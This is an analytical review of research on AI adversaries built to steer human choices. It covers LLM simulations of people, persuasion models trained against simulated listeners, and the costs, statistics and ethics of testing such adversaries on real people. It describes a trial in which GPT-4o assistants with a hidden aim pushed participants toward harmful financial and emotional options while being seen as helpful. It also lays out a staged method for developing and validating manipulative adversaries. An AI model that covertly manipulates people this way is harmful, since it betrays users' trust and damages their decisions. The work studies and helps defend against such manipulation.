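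The twins did somewhat better at matching averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues estimate that a sample of ten real people would come about as close.

They then described five patterns of distortion in the errors. First, the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it imitated. Second, the twins stereotyped people. Their answers were closer still to those the model gave when it knew only the person's demographics. Third, the twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

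The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers expressed more trust in people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern about targeted advertising than the answers of the people they imitated. This would make the twins easy targets for an adversary built to win trust.

The last one, which the team calls hyper-rationality, causes the most trouble for anyone looking for human weaknesses. Twins tended to know the right answer when people didn't. They also didn't show two well-known quirks of human choice, the attraction effect (adding a clearly worse version of one option makes that option more popular) and the compromise effect (people favour the middle option). Defaults, the nudge used in organ donation, had a strong effect on the twins in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic experiment was in the model's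 training data. If so, an adversary trained on twins might rediscover famous biases in their textbook settings but miss them elsewhere.

The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none solved the problem. The older GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.23. Using Centaur as the base made the twins worse, perhaps partly because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because of how the team formatted the questions.

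Survey research from late 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, checked three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

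If simulated groups differ more than real ones, an attack tailored to each group will look more effective in simulation than it would be on real people. A company screening a product could also underestimate the harm to the groups that models represent least accurately.

Repeating a simulation won't reveal these errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study that ran the same survey about meat substitutes in three weekly waves, with people and with three language models. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results well while reproducing the human results less well.

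### The same arguments, tried on models and people

Survey answers show what people think before anyone tries to influence them, but an adversary who wants to practise persuasion needs a model whose answers change when a person's would.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared language models with people using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and showed each reply separately to eight language models. Each model played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view.

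The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also erred in different directions. One of the Gemini models accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected more than 60% of those that had succeeded. An adversary testing the same arguments on both would get a score that was too high from the Gemini model and too low from GLM-4.7.

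These figures probably understate the models' ability a little. A poster may not have read every reply, or may have been persuaded without marking it. Another person might also find it hard to guess what would change a stranger's mind.

People and models agreed more closely on what tends to persuade in general. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility worked best, persuading people 57% of the time and models 66%. Replies that relied on credibility alone persuaded each only about 30% of the time.

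The models differed from people on finer points. Replies that introduced words and ideas missing from the original post persuaded people more often but models less often. Confident language made replies more persuasive only to people. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. An adversary trained on these models would correctly learn to write long replies with many links, but it would also learn to repeat the target's vocabulary and undervalue emotional appeals.

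Training it on several language models at once might not help much, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

Conversations are harder to imitate because the model also has to match when people change their minds. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their agreement with a statement after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then went part of the way back. Language models that simply played the part of a person didn't reproduce these patterns.

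The team built a more structured target that links a main belief, such as "Social media are making people stupid", to a few supporting ones, such as that short videos reduce people's attention spans. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims, a formula adjusts the probability of each belief, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. Conversations with this target scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 65 for an ordinary language model and 80 for real people.

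However, those scores came from another language model. Language models are poor at judging when people change their minds, so I wouldn't take a score equal to that of real people as proof that the target behaves like a person.

The choice of target matters for training. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated target 0.076 in the intended direction, on a scale of 0 to 1, but moved the structured target 0.069 in the opposite direction. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on the target. A developer who uses simulation to pick the best of several adversaries might therefore pick a different one with a different simulator.

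A simulated target can also be too rational to fall for tricks that work on people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the same persuasion task first with a rational bot and then with people. It explains that the results might differ because people may respond to emotion or authority, and may reveal what they want without being asked.

### Persuaders that have practised only on models

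Researchers already train persuaders by reinforcement learning against simulated listeners. In *ToMAP* (2025), one language model argues with another and is rewarded for how far the other's attitude shifts after each exchange. This resembles the second step of the PNAS method, with agreement in place of button presses. But the listener is a general language model that was not first trained on records of how people respond to arguments.

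Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, stayed somewhat closer to human data by building their training environments from records of people persuading each other. They found that even small models became much better persuaders in these environments.

Developers know that the simulated listeners are a weak point. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists bias, drifting behaviour and sensitivity to prompt wording among the problems. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that these listeners are often unrealistically compliant or stubborn for no reason, which fits the split between the models in the ChangeMyView test.

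Training persuaders against varied listeners may help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, persuaders trained against listeners that weighed evidence in several ways changed beliefs more on new cases than persuaders trained only against perfectly logical listeners. The listeners in the new cases were also simulated, so the result shows that the persuaders became more adaptable but doesn't show that they would do better with people.

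No study appears to have trained an adversary against a language model that imitates people and then tested that adversary on real people. Bougie and colleagues came fairly close by tuning a food recommender on simulated users, but they were adjusting an existing system to raise engagement and satisfaction.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the nearest case in persuasion, a study of 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In one of its methods, a model wrote several possible replies and a second, specially trained model chose which to send. The second model judges replies but doesn't play a person who answers back, so the persuader can't use it to practise a whole conversation, such as building trust in the first few messages and exploiting it in the last.

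## What does testing on real people cost, and when is it worth it?

Testing a finished adversary on people can be very cheap. In the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues paid each player 40 cents plus a cent per reward. A player can expect about 25 rewards, so a session costs about 65 cents. At that rate, paying the 157 people who faced the adversary cost roughly $100, before any fees to Amazon.

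Training the adversary on people would have cost far more. The table assumes that each training step takes one choice, that all 18 combinations of settings ran for the full 900,000 steps, and that every session costs 65 cents.

| Part of the search | Calculation | Sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 settings × 900,000 choices ÷ 100 | 162,000 | $105,300 |
| Comparing candidates | 18 settings × 9 checkpoints × 2,000 sessions | 324,000 | $210,600 |
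| Total | | 486,000 | $315,900 |

The learner model made this spending unnecessary. It needed choices from 484 people, which would have cost about $315 to collect at the same rate.

The trust task would have been more expensive still, because a game has only ten rounds and pays more. The team trained each of 18 settings for up to a million steps and tested each at three points, with 15,000 simulated games per test. If a step is one round, that makes up to 2.61 million games. An investor who earns 200 units gets $2.40, so training and testing on people would have cost up to about $6.3 million for each of the two adversaries.

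A team that had to pay for every session would use fewer sessions in its search. If it knew the best settings in advance, one full training run in the two-option task would take 9,000 sessions and cost $5,850. It would also compare candidates less precisely. With 2,000 sessions each, researchers can reliably distinguish two adversaries about 1.5 points apart, if simulated players vary as much as real ones. That precision is of little use here, because the model overestimated the winning adversary's score against people by more than six points.

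### How many people does a comparison need?

The number depends on how much individuals vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. The calculations below use the standard deviation of about 17 points implied by the results of RaCaS, the program that won the choice engineering competition.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, that takes about

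people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection.

| Question | People per group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bias 70% or 50%? (one group) | 8 | $5 |
| Which of two adversaries is better, if they differ by 10 points? | 46 | $60 |
| By 5 points? | 181 | $235 |
| By 2 points? | 1,133 | $1,470 |
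| By 1 point? | 4,532 | $5,890 |

Detecting a difference half as large between two options takes four times as many people. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) extends this rule to many options.

The PNAS test therefore had many more people than it needed to show that the adversary could steer them. But eight people would be a poor basis for a published result, since they could all be unusual in the same way and the margin of error on their average would be about 14 points either way.

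### Dropping weak candidates early

Researchers who want to find the best of several adversaries can stop testing the weak ones early, without measuring exactly how badly they do. Audibert and colleagues introduced a method for this called successive rejects. It tests every candidate on the same number of people and drops the one with the lowest average score, then tests the remaining candidates on more people and drops another, until only one remains.

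*Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) gives the exact numbers. Suppose there are K candidates and T people in total. By the end of the round with j candidates, each of them should have faced

T / (j × L) people, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

With four candidates, L is about 1.58. A budget of 950 people then works out as follows:

| Round | Candidates | People per candidate so far | New people |
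|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 2 | 300 | 200 |

Testing all four candidates on 300 people each would take 1,200 people, so the method saves 250. It saves much more when the list is long. With 20 candidates, it needs about 1,860 people in total to test the two finalists on 300 people each, compared with 6,000 to test all 20 on 300 each.

This procedure can eliminate a good candidate because of unlucky early results. In the 20-candidate example, the first elimination comes after 30 people per candidate, when every average still has a standard error of about three points. If researchers put all 162 candidates from the PNAS search through the same procedure, the first elimination would come after about four people per candidate. Researchers would do better to shorten the list in simulation, where sessions are nearly free, and test only the last few candidates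 on people.

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) proposes a schedule that saves more people for the final rounds. With four candidates and a budget of 950 people, it would drop the first candidate after testing each on 81 people and the second after 137, so that each finalist is tested on 365 in total. In theory, its chance of picking the wrong candidate falls faster as the budget grows, at least in the hardest cases. It also often did better in the paper's simulations, but one of the paper's examples shows that dropping candidates so early can backfire.

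The competition used successive rejects to assign people to reward schedules, and ran separate contests for fixed and reactive schedules. The statistics in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' paper imply that about 600 people played the leading fixed schedule and 131 played each version of RaCaS. Six hundred people were too few to distinguish the leading fixed schedule from the one the RaCaS team had designed by intuition, which was about one point behind. Distinguishing them would take about 4,500 people per schedule, by the formula above.

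As with candidates chosen in simulation, the winner's average tends to be slightly too high, so researchers who want to know the size of its effect should test it again on new people.

### Time, delays and consent

Training the adversary on people would be slow even with unlimited money. If a session takes five minutes and people play one at a time, a single training run of 9,000 sessions takes a month of nonstop play. Many people could play at once, but the adversary would then learn from games played by slightly older versions of itself.

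Repeated play can also change how people behave, and Dan and Loewenstein planned to test each worker only once where possible. Under that rule, the full search would need 486,000 different people, 138 times as many as took part in the competition.

Technical delays limit which adversaries researchers can test. The go/no-go adversary had to run in the player's browser, so the team converted it to JavaScript. That was practical because the network was small and had finished training. If the adversary were still learning, researchers would have to gather results from every browser and send out updated weights. A large language model would be too big to run in the browser on most people's computers.

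Tests on people also need ethical approval and consent. CSIRO's ethics committee approved the PNAS study, and a Hebrew University committee approved the competition. Participants in both agreed to take part, but they didn't know someone was arranging the rewards to steer them. Telling them beforehand would have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

Researchers can make up for some of the deception by debriefing participants, which means telling them the study's real purpose afterwards. Neither published account describes a debriefing. Debriefing matters little when the deception costs someone a few cents, but it would matter much more if people left the study believing bad advice about their health or money.

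Training an adversary on people would create a further ethical problem. A committee can examine a finished adversary and watch it play against the learner model before deciding whether people should face it, but this isn't possible if its tactics are still changing while people play. Training would also expose thousands of people to attempted manipulation, compared with 157 in the PNAS test. These concerns are smaller for a fair or helpful adversary, though its early attempts could still cause harm by accident.

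### A trial run directly on people

A team doesn't need a learner model when it has only a few adversaries to compare and doesn't have to train them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of an AI assistant on 233 people. All three used OpenAI's general language model GPT-4o, with different instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one assistant and to either financial or emotional decisions. The financial decisions were choices of a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work.

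Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a cheap device with an expensive subscription. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The neutral assistant had instructions to help. The manipulative assistant had a hidden aim. It would score 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. The third assistant had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm and inducing guilt. All three also received the participant's personality scores.

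| Change in the preferred option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The table's figures fit better with the paper's overall rate of 49.4% for financial decisions. The difference between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures.

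Harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so they aren't always changes for the worse. The drop in beneficial shifts is clearer evidence that the manipulative assistants kept people away from the good option.

The statistical tests also treat each person's three decisions as if three different people had made them, and there were only about 39 people for each combination of assistant and type of decision. But even if a person's three decisions carried no more information than one, the differences in harmful shifts between the neutral and manipulative assistants would still be too large to attribute to chance.

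The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people shifted, though the groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a modest effect. The trial does show that a team can produce a large effect with a short set of instructions, without training an adversary.

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial group, nobody with the neutral assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but 13% of those with the manipulative assistant did, as did 29% of those whose manipulative assistant also had tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so more people may have noticed. The learner models in the PNAS study only predict choices, so they couldn't provide this kind of evidence.

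Sabour and colleagues built more safeguards into their trial than the two-option studies had. They excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, used invented situations, and told participants afterwards what the study was really about and which options were best. They followed the University of Hong Kong's guidelines for research on people, and the university's ethics committee approved the trial.

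These precautions also limit what the trial can show. The people most at risk weren't in it, and nobody spent any money. A participant who rates a dubious fitness tracker highly in a made-up situation might still refuse to pay for it.

The trial was affordable because it was small. Each person received 80 yuan, about £8, for roughly an hour, so paying the 252 who finished cost about £2,000. If training an adversary took 9,000 people, as in the two-option example, the same pay per person would come to £72,000 for 27,000 conversations.

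### Learning from records of past behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning avoids both live training and the learner model. The adversary learns from existing records of what people saw, what they did and what happened next. In the two-option task, for example, the 484 recorded sessions contain 48,400 choices. A program could score each choice by whether the person picked the target and estimate which rewards tend to lead to more target choices later.

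Hong and colleagues used this approach in a cooking game and needed little data. In one experiment, the system learned from 25 games between people, or 30,000 time steps. The researchers gave it a hand-made summary of the kitchen, including the distances to ingredients and plates, so it had less to learn. When they tested it with ten people, it scored higher than systems that only copied the recorded players.

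A higher score could just mean that the system cooked well by itself. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they also paired each system with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, even though tomato soup earned more. All the systems did about equally well with this partner, which they could not influence. With people, the system that estimated its partner's current strategy did best, so its advantage probably came from changing what people did. With only ten testers, each playing many games, the results are weak evidence of how much people differ.

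Offline learning has also worked with AI advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system that learned from past decisions which kind of help to give people and when. People made more accurate decisions with the version trained for accuracy than with any other type of AI support in the study. Another version was meant to help people learn the task, but they improved significantly only some of the time.

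This is a benign counterpart to the attacks on AI advice, and it was tested on people. The mixed result for learning shows that the method works better for some aims than others. An immediate decision is easier to score than a skill built over many decisions.

| Route | People needed before the final test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on people | Thousands or more | Learns from real reactions to its own tactics | Slow, costly and hard to approve in advance |
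| Train on a learner model | Hundreds, or none if data exist | Can try millions of choices cheaply | May exploit mistakes in the model |
| Learn offline from records | None if suitable records exist | Needs no simulated person | Can't try a new tactic before the human test |

The last drawback is serious when there are many candidates. Researchers who have a learner model can run 2,000 games for each candidate and discard those that fail. If they have only records, they have to use games in which people faced something else to estimate how a candidate would do. That estimate is mostly a guess if the records contain nothing like the candidate's tactics.

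Researchers can use the same data for both approaches. They could train one adversary offline and another on a learner model fitted to the same records, then test both on people. If the offline adversary did better, that would suggest that errors in the learner model had made the other one less effective.

### A test in stages

Researchers can keep the cost down by using people only for questions that simulation can't answer. The numbers below are for the two-option task, at 65 cents a session, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The sizes of the pilot and the randomised test are suggestions.

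| Stage | People | Cost | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record ordinary play | 484 | $315 | Does the learner model predict and reproduce ordinary choices? |
| 2. Train and compare in simulation | 0 | Computing time | Which tactics work on the model? |
| 3. Run a small pilot | 20 | $13 | Does the adversary have a large effect on people? |
| 4. Use successive rejects on four candidates | 950 | $618 | Which candidate steers people most? |
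| 5. Compare the winner with ordinary schedules | 400 | $260 | How large is its effect? |
| 6. Compare warned and unwarned players | 362 | $235 | Does a warning reduce the bias by five points or more? |

The whole sequence takes about 2,200 people and costs $1,440, less than 0.5% of the estimated cost of running the original search on people.

The pilot is the cheapest way to find out whether an adversary works only on the model. With 20 people, a true bias of 70% would almost never give a result below 60%, so a result near 50% is a good reason to return to working on the model. Talking to the players is also useful, because their remarks can suggest new tactics, as they did for RaCaS.

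In the fourth stage, the candidates should include a schedule designed by hand. If it wins, training the adversaries wasn't worth the effort for steering people, although it may still have helped researchers learn something about how people choose.

The fifth stage needs new people, randomly assigned to the adversary or to ordinary schedules. The target is on the left for half of them and on the right for the rest. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 3.3 points either way. A team that only wants to know whether steering is possible can skip the fourth stage and take its best simulated adversary straight from the pilot to this test.

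The sixth stage matters most to anyone who wants to protect people, because a warning is easy to give and could be a useful defence if it works. Researchers could use the same design to test whether higher pay or a second session makes people harder to steer. They could also raise the stakes from cents to a few dollars, as long as players can lose only part of a bonus. No responsible committee would let them put people's savings at risk, so even the last stage can't test how well the adversary would do when people have a great deal to lose.
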